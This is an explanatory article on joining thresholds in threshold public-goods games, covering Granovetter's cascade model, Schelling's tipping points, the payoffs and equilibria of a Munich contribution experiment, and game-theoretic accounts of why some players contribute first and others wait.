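# Joining thresholds in threshold public-goods games: why some people contribute first and others wait

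## What is a joining threshold, and how does it differ from the group's target?

In a threshold public-goods game, a group receives a shared benefit only if its members' contributions reach a fixed target, which economists call the provision point. The benefit is a public good because every member enjoys it, including those who gave nothing. Petitions work in roughly this way. Around 2010, a petition on the British government's site needed 500 signatures to be eligible for an official response, and any response went to signers and non-signers alike.

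A person's joining threshold is the number of others who must have joined before that person joins. For example, when people can see how many others have signed a petition and can choose when to sign, some sign first, others wait until it has hundreds of signatures, and many never sign. The idea comes from sociology. Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) applied it to riots, strikes and the spread of birth control in Korean villages.

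The game has a separate origin. In *Provision of Public Goods and the MCS Experimental Paradigm*, Rapoport (1985) analysed experiments that van de Kragt, Orbell and Dawes reported in 1983. In those experiments, each subject received some money and chose privately whether to give it up for a good that needed a set number of contributors. In *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods*, Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984) worked out the equilibria of such games.

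### The game in numbers

*Individual Differences and Contribution Sequences in Threshold Public Goods* (Schüssler, Schüssler and Mühlbauer, 2018) reports a Munich experiment in which each member of an eight-person group received 100 tokens. Players could contribute all 100 or keep them all. If at least five contributed, the group earned 3,500 tokens, split equally among all eight. Otherwise, the group earned nothing and the contributors lost their tokens.

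When the group meets its target, each player receives an eighth of the 3,500 tokens, or 437.5. A contributor finishes with that amount, and a non-contributor, who kept the original 100, finishes with 537.5. When the group misses its target, a contributor finishes with 0 and a non-contributor with 100. A player's payoff depends on the player's own choice and on how many of the other seven contribute.

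| | 0 to 3 others contribute | Exactly 4 others contribute | 5 to 7 others contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player contributes | 0 | 437.5 | 437.5 |
| Player keeps the tokens | 100 | 100 | 537.5 |
| Gain from contributing | −100 | +337.5 | −100 |

(The translated instructions in the paper's appendix give the benefit as 2,800 tokens, which would make the four payoffs 350, 450, 0 and 100. The signs in the bottom row stay the same, and so do the equilibria in which each player makes a definite choice.)

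Contributing pays only in the middle column, where exactly four others contribute and the player is pivotal, bringing the group to its provision point. With fewer than four other contributors, the group misses that point anyway and the player loses the 100 tokens. With five or more, the group would have received the benefit without the player's contribution. Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, give the general rule: if the good needs k contributors out of n players, a player is pivotal when exactly k − 1 of the other n − 1 contribute.

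The payoffs in the table determine the Nash equilibria, the combinations of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own. If each player either definitely contributes or definitely keeps the tokens (a "pure" strategy), there are two kinds. In one, nobody contributes, because a player who contributed alone would end up with 0 tokens instead of 100. In the other, exactly five contribute. A contributor who withdrew would leave the group with only four and fall from 437.5 to 100, while a sixth contributor would fall from 537.5 to 437.5. No other number is stable. With one to four contributors, each of them loses 100 tokens without securing the group's benefit. With six or more, any one of them could withdraw and the group would still get its benefit.

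This result depends on the no-refund rule. If the experimenters returned the tokens when the group missed its target, the −100 in the left-hand column would become 0, and a group with one, two or three contributors would also be in equilibrium, since none of them would gain by stopping. Palfrey and Rosenthal proved more generally that every pure equilibrium of the game without a refund is also an equilibrium of the game with one, and that the refund may create others.

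All eight players prefer having five contributors to having none, because even the contributors end up with 437.5 tokens instead of 100. Having five contributors also gives the group its highest total, 3,800 tokens, compared with 800 when nobody contributes and 3,500 when everybody does.

"Exactly five contribute" describes 56 different equilibria, one for each way of picking five people out of eight. A given player contributes in 35 of them and keeps the tokens in the other 21. Each player prefers the equilibria in which they keep their tokens, because they end up with 100 more. The rules don't specify who should contribute, so a player who has studied the table knows that five people ought to contribute but not whether to be one of them.

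Suppose the eight must choose at the same moment, without talking, and that each contributes with the same probability p. Nöldeke and Peña show that such a p is an equilibrium when the chance of being pivotal equals the cost of contributing as a share of the benefit. For the Munich game with its 3,500 tokens the condition is

35 × p⁴ × (1 − p)³ = 100 / 437.5 ≈ 0.229,

where 35 is the number of ways in which four of the other seven can contribute. Apart from p = 0, which is always an equilibrium, there are two solutions, at about 0.44 and 0.70. Even at 0.70, the better of the two, the group misses its target about one time in five and lands on exactly five contributors only about a quarter of the time. The rest of the time it overshoots. Each player earns about 381 tokens on average, which is less than a contributor earns when five people manage to sort themselves out. If players can watch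 one another and wait, they have a way of doing the sorting: the sixth person can see that five are already in.

### The provision point and the joining threshold

The word "threshold" has two meanings in this literature that are easy to confuse. In the name of the game, it means the group's target, or provision point, while in Granovetter's work it describes an individual. The Munich group had one provision point, five, which the experimenters chose and announced to everybody. It also had eight joining thresholds, one per player, which nobody announced and which could all have been different.

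A joining threshold is a count of people, but the group's target is sometimes measured in other units. *Leadership without Leaders?* (Margetts, John and colleagues, 2013) reports an Oxford experiment in which each player could give some or all of 10 tokens. The target, or provision point, was 60 per cent of the most the group could give, which is 48 tokens for a group of eight.

Granovetter defined a person's threshold as the point where the perceived benefits of joining begin to exceed the perceived costs. His running example was a riot, where each rioter's chance of arrest shrinks as the crowd grows, so the cost of joining falls. Someone who gets a lot out of rioting and doesn't much mind arrest will join early, while a respectable citizen with a job to lose will wait for a very large crowd or stay out.

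A starter, whom Granovetter called an "instigator", has a threshold of zero and will act when nobody else has. A late joiner comes in only after many others have, and a non-contributor never joins. A cascade occurs when each person's joining meets the next person's threshold.

Two players in the Munich game can face the same provision point of five contributions but have different joining thresholds, say zero and three. The player with a threshold of zero puts 100 tokens into an empty account. The player with a threshold of three waits until three contributions are in, then becomes the fourth contributor. The group is still one contribution short, and both players will lose everything they put in if no one else contributes.

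The payoff table does not by itself fix a player's joining threshold. Its columns count how many others will have contributed by the end of the round, whereas a joining threshold refers to how many have contributed so far, and a player may expect that number to grow, perhaps because of their own contribution. The table does fix the threshold for a player who cares only about their own tokens and treats the number of contributions so far as final. Such a player does not gain from contributing until four others have, so their threshold is four, one below the provision point, and if all eight players reasoned this way, none would contribute.

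The table also fits Granovetter's model less neatly than a riot does. In his basic model, a person's net benefit crosses zero only once, so the person stays out below some level of participation and joins above it. In the Munich game, the net benefit is positive only when exactly four others contribute. Granovetter said such cases needed a more complicated model, and gave the example of a stranger choosing a restaurant on a Saturday evening, who distrusts an empty one but will not queue for a packed one. A player who waits until contributing is safe may find there is no longer a reason to contribute, though one who dislikes free-riding might contribute anyway.

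Granovetter warned that thresholds are "purely behavioral", so knowing when someone acts does not tell us what that person thinks is right. He drew the point from David Matza's interviews with delinquent boys. Most of them did not think it right to break the law, or even particularly want to, but they had low thresholds for stealing cars because a boy who held back once others had joined in lost face. By the same reasoning, we cannot conclude that early contributors in a public-goods game are generous or that late ones are selfish.

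A threshold does not imply that other people are the main influence on someone's choice. Granovetter imagined a person in poor health, wearing a suit marked "dry-clean only", who puts up an umbrella when very few others have. The person's health and suit are the main reasons for this choice, and the model represents their effect as a lower threshold.

He also held that a person's threshold for joining a riot depends on the costs and benefits of that particular riot, so it may differ in the next one. He assumed only that thresholds often stay the same long enough for the outcome to settle. Because thresholds depend on the situation, the provision point can influence them, though it is not itself a joining threshold. Schüssler and colleagues raised the provision point from five to seven for some groups, and a player willing to go first when four more people are needed might hesitate when six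 more are needed.

### Choosing one's moment

Experimenters can observe joining thresholds only if players act in sequence and can see something of what the others do. They arrange this with the real-time protocol, which lets a player contribute at any moment of a round. *Revocable commitments to public goods provision under the real‐time protocol of play* (Goren, Rapoport and Kurzban, 2004) describes the protocol as letting players determine the order and timing of their decisions. Players in that study could take a contribution back during the round. In the Munich experiment a contribution was final, which made going first a real commitment.

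Social information is what a player sees of the others' contributions so far. Margetts and colleagues use the term for the running totals that petition sites and online charity collections display, and their laboratory screens showed players a similar count. Each contributor in a round has a joining rank (first, second, third and so on) and a count at joining, which is the number of others already in and so equals the rank minus one. The count at joining is observed, and it can differ from the player's joining threshold, which is a disposition. For example, someone with a threshold of one who is slow to click may find three contributions already made.

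Under this real-time protocol, a player who sees four contributions knows that their own would be pivotal, because one more secures the benefit. Nobody knows this when all eight choose at once. The fifth contributor can exchange a likely 100 tokens for a certain 437.5. Schüssler and colleagues point out that this player faces no uncertainty about whether the group will reach its target, unlike everyone who contributed earlier.

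A related design, the collective-risk game, spreads contributions over ten rounds. *When Fairness Is Not Enough* describes it as a threshold public-goods game built to resemble problems such as climate change. Players contribute from an initial endowment towards a group target. If they reach it, they keep whatever they have not contributed, and if they fall short, they risk losing that too.

In the Munich game, all eight players have the same 100 tokens and the same payoff table, and in the groups with social information they all see the same count. The payoffs give no player more reason than another to go first, so they cannot explain why players contribute at different times. Contributions came throughout rounds of 60 to 90 seconds, after about 25 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of about 23 seconds. The Oxford players also started each round with equal endowments, yet Margetts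 and colleagues found that a few often went first and a few almost always joined at the end.

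## How does a spread of thresholds set the order of joining and the final turnout?

Once the joining thresholds in a group are known, working out who joins is mostly a matter of counting. People with a threshold of zero join first, which may lead people with a threshold of one or two to join, and then others in turn may follow. Granovetter expressed this process as an equation that uses the thresholds, whatever the reasons behind them, to predict how many people will eventually join.

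Let r(t) be the share of the group that has joined by step t, and let F(r) be the share whose threshold is r or lower. F is the cumulative distribution of thresholds. Everyone whose threshold is at or below the current share will have joined by the next step, so

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)).

If 60 per cent of a crowd has joined after two steps, for example, the share after three steps is the share of people with thresholds of 60 per cent or less. The process starts from zero and stops when a step adds nobody, which happens where F(r) = r. Nobody drops out in this basic version, so the total never falls and always settles. On a graph, more people are willing to join than have joined while the curve F is above the 45-degree diagonal, so the total rises to the point where the curve first comes down to the diagonal. The equation also works in head counts, with F(r) as the number of people whose threshold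 is r or lower.

Granovetter's main example is a crowd of 100 people in a square, with one person at each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That brings in the person with threshold 1, those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on, one person at a time, until all 100 are rioting.

He then replaced the person whose threshold was 1 with someone whose threshold was 2. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51, but turnout falls from 100 to one because nobody is willing to be second after the starter breaks the window. A newspaper would probably describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker, though 99 of the 100 people are the same.

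The position of the gap determines where a cascade stops. If the missing threshold had been 60, the riot would have stopped at 60 people. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) gives the general condition for everyone to join: for every whole number L from zero to one less than the group's size, more than L people must have thresholds of L or lower. The cascade stops at the smallest L for which this fails.

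### Crowds drawn at random

A crowd with exactly one person at each threshold would be very unlikely, so Granovetter imagined a large city where every threshold from 0 to 99 per cent is equally common and crowds of 100 gather at random. The chance that a crowd contains no starter, so that nobody riots, is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 0.37. The chance that it contains one starter and nobody with a threshold of 1, so that the starter riots alone, is about 0.14. About half of these crowds therefore produce at most one rioter. Fewer than 3% of crowds end with everyone rioting. Because crowds gather at random, two cities with identical populations could easily have different histories of rioting.

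Granovetter also tried normally distributed thresholds in a crowd of 100, keeping the mean at 25 and increasing the standard deviation. The equilibrium number of rioters rose gradually to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2. With further increases, it fell slowly towards 50, because with a very large spread half the crowd would riot regardless of what others did and the other half never would.

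The jump comes from a bottleneck at about six rioters. At a standard deviation of 12.2, about two people in 100 are starters, because the bell curve puts some thresholds below zero and these count as zero. The starters bring in a few more people, but at about six rioters the curve F only just touches the diagonal, meaning that almost exactly six people are willing to join a riot of six. With slightly less spread the riot stops there, but with slightly more, someone is willing to be next, and the riot soon reaches the many people whose thresholds are near 25. A change in the crowd too small for anyone to notice would therefore make the difference between six rioters and nearly 100. Granovetter admitted that he had no sociological explanation to go with the mathematics.

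All these calculations assume that people give everyone else equal weight. Suppose instead that friends count double. A person with a threshold of 50 per cent would normally stay out if 48 people in a crowd of 100 were rioting. But if he has 20 friends in the crowd and 15 of them are rioting, the weighted share is 63 out of 120, or 52.5 per cent, and he joins. Extra weight for friends can also stop a cascade. In Granovetter's simulations of the 0-to-99 crowd, the most common result under most settings was a single rioter. This complication does not arise in the Munich experiment, because the players who had social information all saw the same anonymous count.

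### Tipping points

The idea of a threshold came from work on racial segregation in American housing. In Schelling's (1971) *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, each resident moved out when the ratio of the other race to their own in the neighbourhood passed their personal limit. Each departure changed the ratio and could push another resident past their limit, so a neighbourhood could become entirely Black or entirely white even if its residents preferred some mixture. Granovetter adapted these thresholds for leaving into thresholds for joining.

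In his 1978 book *Micromotives and Macrobehavior*, Schelling applied the same reasoning to faculty seminars, volleyball games, bank runs and many other cases. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, he used a smooth curve and looked for all of its equilibria, whereas Granovetter asked which equilibrium a group would reach starting from zero.

When most people have middling thresholds, the curve F is S-shaped, nearly flat at first, then steep, then nearly flat again. It can cross the diagonal three times. *Threshold Models* (2009), a set of lecture notes, gives an example with a mean threshold of 40 per cent of the population and a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Participation can settle at about 3 per cent or at 99.9 per cent. The middle crossing, at about 29 per cent, is the tipping point. Just below it, fewer people are willing to take part than are taking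 part, so participation falls back to 3 per cent, while just above it participation climbs until nearly everyone takes part.

Kearns (2018), in *Incentives and Collective Behavior*, explains how to trace changes in participation on a graph. The path starts at some level of participation on the horizontal axis and goes up to the curve, across to the diagonal, then vertically back to the curve, and repeats the last two moves.

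The tipping point in this example is well below the average threshold of 40 per cent. Schelling likewise observed that even if most Americans could tolerate a neighbourhood that was 20 per cent Black, tipping would tend to occur at quite different percentages. *Tipping and the Dynamics of Segregation*, which uses US census data from 1970 to 2000, reports tipping-like behaviour in most cities, at minority shares ranging from 5 to 20 per cent.

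Small groups can have tipping points too. *Threshold Models* describes a group of ten in which nine people have thresholds of 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6 and 8, and one will never join. There is no starter, so a group that begins at zero stays at zero. But if five people were taking part, the total would rise to seven, then eight, then nine. These people respond to the turnout they expect, so a believable rumour that five will come is enough to start this growth. Players who respond only to contributions shown on a screen would need five actual contributions.

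### A cascade in a group of eight

The same arithmetic applies to a threshold public-goods game. Suppose eight players with thresholds of 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7 play under the Munich rules, with a provision point of five.

| Contributions so far | Thresholds of those who join next | New total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 and 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 and 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 |
| 6 | 6 | 7 |
| 7 | 7 | 8 |

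The group reaches its target at the third step and carries on until everyone has contributed.

If the starter leaves, none of the other seven contributes, although two of them were waiting for only one other person. Suppose one of the seven then contributes by mistake. If it is one of the three most cautious players, with thresholds of 5, 6 and 7, the two players with thresholds of 1 follow, then those with thresholds of 2 and 3, and the group reaches five contributions. If it is one of the other four, the remaining three follow, but the group stops at four, one short, because the player who made the mistake would have followed once others contributed and so adds no extra contribution.

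A gap in the middle can leave the group worse off than a missing starter. If the starter is back but the player whose threshold was 3 now has a threshold of 5, the number of contributors goes 1, 3, 4 and stops. Four people have given up 100 tokens each, and the group gets nothing. A stalled cascade in Granovetter's square is a smaller riot, but in a game with a provision point and no refund, stalling one contributor short of the target is the worst result the group can have.

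Suppose each of the eight people is equally likely to have any threshold from 0 to 7. Counting the possible groups gives a 34 per cent chance that nobody contributes, a 31 per cent chance that between one and four people contribute and lose their tokens, and a 35 per cent chance that the group reaches its target. In most of the groups that succeed, all eight contribute.

### Joining after the target

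The last three contributions in the table add nothing to the group's benefit, because the first five have already secured it. The plain model still predicts that the players with thresholds of 5, 6 and 7 will contribute, because each joins once the number of earlier contributors reaches their threshold. That prediction is reasonable for a riot, where a bigger crowd is safer, but odd for a game in which the reward stops growing at five contributions.

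The basic model allows a player's net benefit to cross zero only once, but in the Munich game it crosses twice, turning positive when four others contribute and negative again when five do. Granovetter wrote that one can still calculate participation step by step in such cases, but it may never settle. He gave the example of cautious rioters who join when half the crowd has joined and leave when the total passes 90 per cent, for fear of official reprisals.

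*Threshold Models* deals with crowding by giving each person a second, upper threshold of turnout, above which they stay away. Turnout at each step is the share of people who have passed their lower threshold minus the share who have passed their upper one. In one example, turnout starts at 20 per cent, rises to 60 and then 80, falls to 70, and settles at about 73.

Munich players could not take a contribution back, so an upper threshold would only keep new people from joining. If all eight players in the example refuse to contribute once more than four others have, the number of contributors rises from 1 to 3 to 5 and stops there. The three most cautious players then get the benefit without contributing.

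Thresholds alone cannot show that the last three contributions were wasted because, as Granovetter acknowledged, they don't measure how well off anyone is at the end. He replaced game theory's table of payoffs with a single number per person. This let him model a crowd of very different people who act one after another, which the game theory of the time did badly.

### When people are slightly unpredictable

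Someone with a threshold of 25 in Granovetter's model never joins at 24 and always joins at 25. Macy and Evtushenko replaced this rule with a probability of joining,

p = 1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L))),

where T is the person's threshold, L is the share of the group that has already joined (both in per cent), and m sets how sharply the person responds. When L equals T, the probability is one half. At m = 0.2, the setting for most of their simulations, a person with a threshold of 25 per cent has a 0.7 per cent chance of joining when nobody else has, a 27 per cent chance when 20 per cent have joined, and a 73 per cent chance when 30 per cent have. They also let people drop out again, since otherwise everybody would join eventually if the simulation ran for long enough.

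Surprisingly, Macy and Evtushenko found that this extra randomness made outcomes easier to predict in large groups. They drew 100 groups of each size at random, with thresholds from the bell curve at its critical point, where the mean is 25 per cent and the standard deviation is 12.2.

| Group size | Average turnout, fixed thresholds | Spread between groups, fixed thresholds | Spread between groups, with randomness |
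|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8% | about 27 points | 21 points |
| 100 | 25% | 42 points | near 0 |
| 1,000 | 26% | 41 points | 0 |

(The spread is the standard deviation of turnout across the simulated groups, in percentage points.)

With fixed thresholds, about a quarter of the groups of 100 reached nearly full turnout and the rest failed. With a little randomness, all of them reached full turnout within about 25 steps, and groups of 1,000 needed only about 10. A gap in the thresholds permanently stops a deterministic cascade, but with randomness somebody in a large group soon joins a little early and the cascade continues. Cascades also got past the gaps when Macy and Evtushenko went back to a sharp threshold and gave each person a 3 per cent chance of doing the opposite of what it required, so the effect doesn't depend on a smooth probability curve.

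Randomness can also make up for a shortage of starters. In Macy and Evtushenko's simulations, a few people joining by chance sometimes set off a cascade in groups where too few people had low thresholds to start one. They call this "spontaneous instigation". The reverse, in which random dropping out ruined a cascade that would have succeeded, never happened in their simulations.

Groups of ten remained almost as unpredictable as before because a small random sample tends to have wider gaps between one threshold and the next, and fewer people who might close a gap by joining before their threshold is reached. When nobody has joined yet, the chance that somebody joins at a given step is about one in two among 100 people with thresholds of 25 per cent, but about one in fifteen among ten such people.

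Laboratory groups are about that size, so of two groups of eight drawn from the same pool of students, one may end up with no contributors and the other with eight, even if the average student was equally willing in both. To learn about the students, an experimenter has to observe many groups, or the same people over many rounds.

The simulations differ from the Munich game in ways that could change the size of the effect. They have no provision point, and their members can drop out, so a chance joiner in a group of ten may leave at the next step. A Munich player's contribution stayed on the screen for the others to respond to, which should give a single impulsive contribution more influence. But a Munich round lasted only 60 to 90 seconds, which left little time for impulsive contributions to occur.

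### Order of joining and clock time

With fixed thresholds, nobody joins before enough others have, so a player with a threshold of three cannot be among the first three contributors. Once enough others have joined, the order is less definite. In the group of eight, the players with thresholds of 2 and 3 join at the same step, and either could click first. People with lower thresholds therefore tend to join earlier, but two people next to each other in the ranking can easily join in reverse order.

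Final turnout depends less on how fast people act. If nobody drops out, there is no upper threshold, and the round lasts long enough, slow players and quick players reach the same total. Macy and Evtushenko got nearly identical results whether their simulated people all decided at once or each responded to the total at the moment of deciding.

Granovetter's model uses discrete steps with no fixed length in seconds, and he left a continuous-time version for later. If each step in the group of eight took ten seconds, the group would reach its target after 30 seconds and full turnout after 60. If each step took 20 seconds, a 90-second round would end with six contributors, and the last two people would look like people who never join.

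If players stop contributing once the target is met, speed also determines who pays. Suppose four contributions are in and the two remaining players both have a threshold of three. The one who clicks first becomes the fifth contributor and finishes with 437.5 tokens, while the other sees that the target has been met and finishes with 537.5. Each would prefer the other to click first, but a threshold of three does not determine how long either will wait. The model also has starters contribute at the first step, so it cannot explain why someone willing to go first would wait 20 seconds with no contributions on the screen.

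## Why would a rational player go first, and why would another wait?

Granovetter's equation takes each person's threshold as given. To explain a threshold, we need to ask what the player expects the others to do next. That expectation depends heavily on whether players move in a fixed order or choose when to move.

### When the order is fixed

Suppose the eight Munich players had to decide one after another, each seeing all the earlier choices and getting only one turn. All eight care only about their own tokens and know this about one another. Backward induction starts with the last decision and works towards the first. The eighth player contributes only if exactly four others have, because only then does giving up 100 tokens bring in 437.5. The seventh player knows this, so with four contributions in, the seventh keeps the tokens and leaves the eighth to make the fifth contribution. With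 three in, the group needs both of them, so the seventh contributes and the eighth follows.

The same reasoning applies to every earlier player, who contributes only if the group needs everyone who is left. The first player keeps the tokens because seven people are still to come and five contributions are enough. So do the second and third. The group then needs all five remaining players, and they all contribute. The first three finish with 537.5 tokens each and the last five with 437.5.

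An early contribution would not change the group's outcome here. If the first player contributed, the next three would refuse and the last four would contribute. The first player's contribution would save the fourth player 100 tokens.

The prediction does require early players to place a lot of trust in later ones. When the fourth player decides, the group needs that player and all four who come later. If each of those four follows with probability q, independently of the others, contributing pays only if 437.5 × q⁴ is more than 100, so q must be above about 0.69.

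A fixed order seems to help real groups. In *Provision of Step-Level Public Goods*, Erev and Rapoport (1990) tested groups of five in which the good required three contributors. Groups that moved in sequence, with full information about earlier choices, did significantly better than groups whose members chose simultaneously. In a second experiment, players who saw only earlier refusals did better than players who saw only earlier contributions. Backward induction suggests this is because a player who sees two refusals knows that everyone else, themselves included, must contribute, while a player who sees two contributions knows only that one more is needed and may leave it to someone else.

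Going first is less of an advantage if later players resent having to contribute the larger share. In the two-player experiment *Simultaneous and Sequential Contributions to Step-level Public Goods*, a fixed order improved both provision and payoffs. But second movers often punished first movers who had given less than half of the target, which players who cared only about their own money would not do.

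### When players choose their own moment

In the fixed order, the first three players could make the others contribute because their refusals were final. Under the real-time protocol, everyone knows that a player who has kept their tokens for ten seconds can still contribute in the eleventh, so waiting doesn't commit anyone to refusing. Each player would like the others to contribute, and none can prove that they won't contribute themselves. The game therefore becomes a contest of waiting, which game theorists call a war of attrition.

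Players may not want to commit to giving little, even when they can. Nosenzo and Sefton (2012) ran an experiment based on Hal Varian's model, in which a person who values the good highly can commit early to a low contribution and leave the rest to someone else. Their subjects avoided that order of moves and tended to delay.

The theory of waiting is simplest when one contributor is enough, a situation called the volunteer's dilemma. Bliss and Nalebuff (1984), in *Dragon-slaying and ballroom dancing*, assumed that everyone values the good equally but knows only their own cost of providing it. In their equilibrium, people with higher costs wait longer, so the person with the lowest cost volunteers.

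Battaglini and Palfrey (2024), in *Dynamic Collective Action and the Power of Large Numbers*, work through a version in which people decide period by period. Let v be the benefit, c a person's cost, x the chance that nobody else volunteers in the current period, and δ the value today of one token next period. Volunteering now is worth v − c. For someone who would volunteer next period if nobody else had, waiting is worth

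(1 − x)v + δx(v − c).

Setting the two payoffs equal gives the cost at which a person is indifferent between volunteering and waiting. If x is 0.8 and δ is 0.95, that cost is a sixth of the benefit. People with lower costs volunteer at once and everyone else waits. If nobody volunteers, everyone learns that no one's cost is below the cutoff, and the cutoff gradually rises towards v. As long as one person's cost is below the benefit, someone eventually provides the good, but after a delay.

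Bilodeau and Slivinski (1994), in *Toilet Cleaning and Department Chairing*, assume that everyone knows everyone else's costs and benefits, and reach a starker conclusion. If the game can go on forever, any member of the group can be the volunteer in equilibrium. If the game has an end, each person has a last date on which the remaining benefit still justifies the cost of volunteering. Suppose Ann's last date is in month ten and everyone else's is in month six or earlier. After month six, only Ann would still find volunteering worthwhile, so she would do it. Just before month six, the others therefore prefer to wait for her, and because she knows this, she might as well volunteer then. The same reasoning applies at every earlier date, so Ann volunteers immediately.

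Ann may be the person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost, the most impatient, or the one who will enjoy the result for longest. Bilodeau and Slivinski point out that professors near retirement should therefore be less likely to volunteer to chair their department. But nobody in this model waits, and it requires people to differ in some way. The Munich players had identical payoffs and still waited. Private differences, as in Bliss and Nalebuff's model, seem to explain that delay better.

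Being able to wait can also help a group settle who acts. *The Evolution of Strategic Timing in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (Hilbe, Abou Chakra and colleagues, 2013) reports a 1993 finding by the sociologist Jeroen Weesie that letting players choose when to volunteer in the volunteer's dilemma greatly improves coordination and makes each person more likely to volunteer. When costs differ, the person with the lowest cost volunteers without delay. Weesie's *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma* (1994) added uncertainty about the other players. In that version, each person decides how long to hold out and loses something by waiting.

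### When the group needs several contributors

The first of five required contributors depends on four others to complete the job, unlike a volunteer who can complete it alone. Admati and Perry (1991), in *Joint Projects without Commitment*, studied partners who take turns adding to a project and cannot recover their contributions, and found that worthwhile projects may never be finished. According to Battaglini and Palfrey, Marx and Matthews (2000) let people contribute simultaneously in each period and found that, despite delays, efficient outcomes are generally attainable if the benefit jumps when the group reaches its target. The Munich game has such a jump. Tajika (2019), in *Contribute once! Full efficiency in a dynamic contribution game*, proved a stronger result for a game in which each player may contribute only once but can choose any amount. If there are at least as many periods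 as players, the group always completes the good in the first period.

All this assumes that players know one another's preferences. Battaglini and Palfrey drop that assumption for groups that need several contributors. Members with costs below the current cutoff join, and the others wait. Each contribution makes success more likely because the group needs one fewer. If nobody contributes for a while, players become more pessimistic because the delay suggests that the remaining people have high costs, though they may also be procrastinating, and the players can't tell which.

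The process can therefore stop for good, even when enough people would gain from success. This happens when the most willing person left would lose by joining alone and expects nobody else to follow. The others still waiting have higher costs and even less reason to join. This cannot happen when one contributor is enough, because that person's contribution guarantees success.

The model also offers a possible explanation for joining thresholds. Someone with a high cost stays out at first, but may join after several others have, because the group is now closer to its target. An observer who saw only how many had joined would say that this person had a high threshold. But in the model, the person's decision also depends on how long the group took to reach that number.

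Large groups have a harder time when a fixed share of their members must contribute. Battaglini and Palfrey show that as such a group grows, everyone's expected gain falls to zero in every equilibrium. Each person's contribution becomes less likely to be decisive, so fewer people find it worthwhile to contribute, while the number of contributors required keeps rising.

### The 0.23 condition and the value of waiting

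Suppose first that a player has to decide now or never. Let P₁ be the chance that the group will reach its target if the player contributes, and P₀ the chance if the player doesn't. Contributing is worth 437.5 × P₁ on average, and keeping the tokens is worth 100 + 437.5 × P₀. Contributing pays if

P₁ − P₀ > 100 / 437.5 ≈ 0.23.

The contribution must raise the group's chance of success by at least 23 percentage points. When everyone chooses at the same time, this increase equals the player's chance of being pivotal, and McBride (2010) states the rule in that form in *Threshold uncertainty in discrete public good games*. According to Bolle (2017), in *A Behavioral Theory of Equilibrium Selection*, the political economist Anthony Downs stated the same condition for voting in words rather than symbols in 1957.

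Under the real-time protocol, a contribution can also raise the chance of success by persuading others to join. A starter who thinks the group has a 20 per cent chance of success without their contribution and a 50 per cent chance with it passes the test, even though four more people have to contribute.

But a player may also be able to wait and contribute later. Suppose the player can see the final count of the others' contributions before deciding, and the others will act the same way whatever this player does. Waiting is then never worse than contributing early, and is usually 100 tokens better. If three or fewer have contributed, the player keeps 100 tokens that an early contribution would have wasted. If five or more have, the player keeps the 100 tokens and gets the benefit as well. If exactly four have, the player contributes and ends up with 437.5, the same as if they had gone early.

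A player who cares only about tokens therefore gains by going first only if doing so makes others more likely to join, or if waiting might mean contributing too late. Passing the 0.23 test is not enough reason to go first if the player could pass it again ten seconds later with better information.

The same logic appears in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), which considers people who can adopt something, reject it or delay, where only delay is reversible. Delay has option value because it lets a person learn from what others do. Those who act early get nothing in return for the useful information they give others, so people can wait longer than is good for the group.

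But not everyone can be last. If four Munich players have contributed and the other four all wait until the final instant, those four must decide simultaneously. In the symmetric equilibrium, each contributes with a probability of about 39 per cent, and there is a 14 per cent chance that none does. The group then misses its target by one contribution, which any of the four would have made had they known the others wouldn't.

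One step earlier, the group has three contributions and five remaining players, with just enough time for one of them to act before the final instant. If that player contributes, the group has the 86 per cent chance of success just described, and contributing is worth about 376 tokens on average. The value of waiting depends on what the player expects to happen at the end. If nobody would contribute then, waiting is worth 100 tokens, so the player should contribute now. In another equilibrium, each of the five contributes at the last instant with a probability of 52 per cent. Waiting is then worth about 415 tokens, so the player should wait.

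The option to wait does not always reduce participation. *Strategic Delay and Coordination Efficiency in Global Games* (2026) studies people who have imperfect private information about whether a risky joint action will work. Under certain conditions, at least as many of them take the risk when they can delay as when they must all decide at once, though higher participation need not mean higher payoffs.

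### How equal payoffs produce different thresholds

Beliefs alone can produce the whole range of thresholds from zero to four. Take a player who thinks that the group will fail without them, but that if they join, each of the remaining players will follow with the same probability. The table gives the lowest probability at which contributing pays, first for a player who simply maximises expected tokens and then for a cautious one. (The cautious player values an amount of money at its square root, a common way to represent dislike of risk, and so needs a 48 per cent chance of success instead of 23.)

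| Contributions so far | Others who must still follow | Probability needed, neutral player | Probability needed, cautious player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 of 7 | 37% | 49% |
| 1 | 3 of 6 | 29% | 41% |
| 2 | 2 of 5 | 18% | 30% |
| 3 | 1 of 4 | 6% | 15% |
| 4 | none | any | any |

A neutral player who thinks each of the others has a 40 per cent chance of following is a starter. A neutral player who puts the chance at 25 per cent has a threshold of two, and one who puts it at 10 per cent has a threshold of three. The cautious player who puts it at 40 per cent also has a threshold of two, so an observer could not tell this player from the neutral player who puts it at 25 per cent.

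A player who cares about the others needs a smaller rise in the chance of success to justify contributing. If they value a token for each other member at a fraction a of a token for themselves, and the others' contributions stay the same, the required rise is 0.23 / (1 + 7a). That is 0.13 at a = 0.1, and 0.03 for someone who values everyone as much as themselves. A student who is short of money may feel the loss of 100 tokens as if it were 150, and would then need a rise of 0.34. Doubling the group's benefit would halve the required rise for everyone.

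McBride tested whether beliefs have the predicted effect. Before each choice, students in groups of five at the University of California, Los Angeles, estimated how likely it was that none, one, two, three or four of the others would contribute, and he paid them for accuracy. Students contributed more often when they thought their contribution was more likely to be pivotal, but their choices did not follow the rule of maximising expected payoff. Beliefs about being pivotal therefore seem to matter, but the 0.23 condition is a poor guide to exactly where a given person will switch. The students chose simultaneously, so the experiment did not test the value of waiting.

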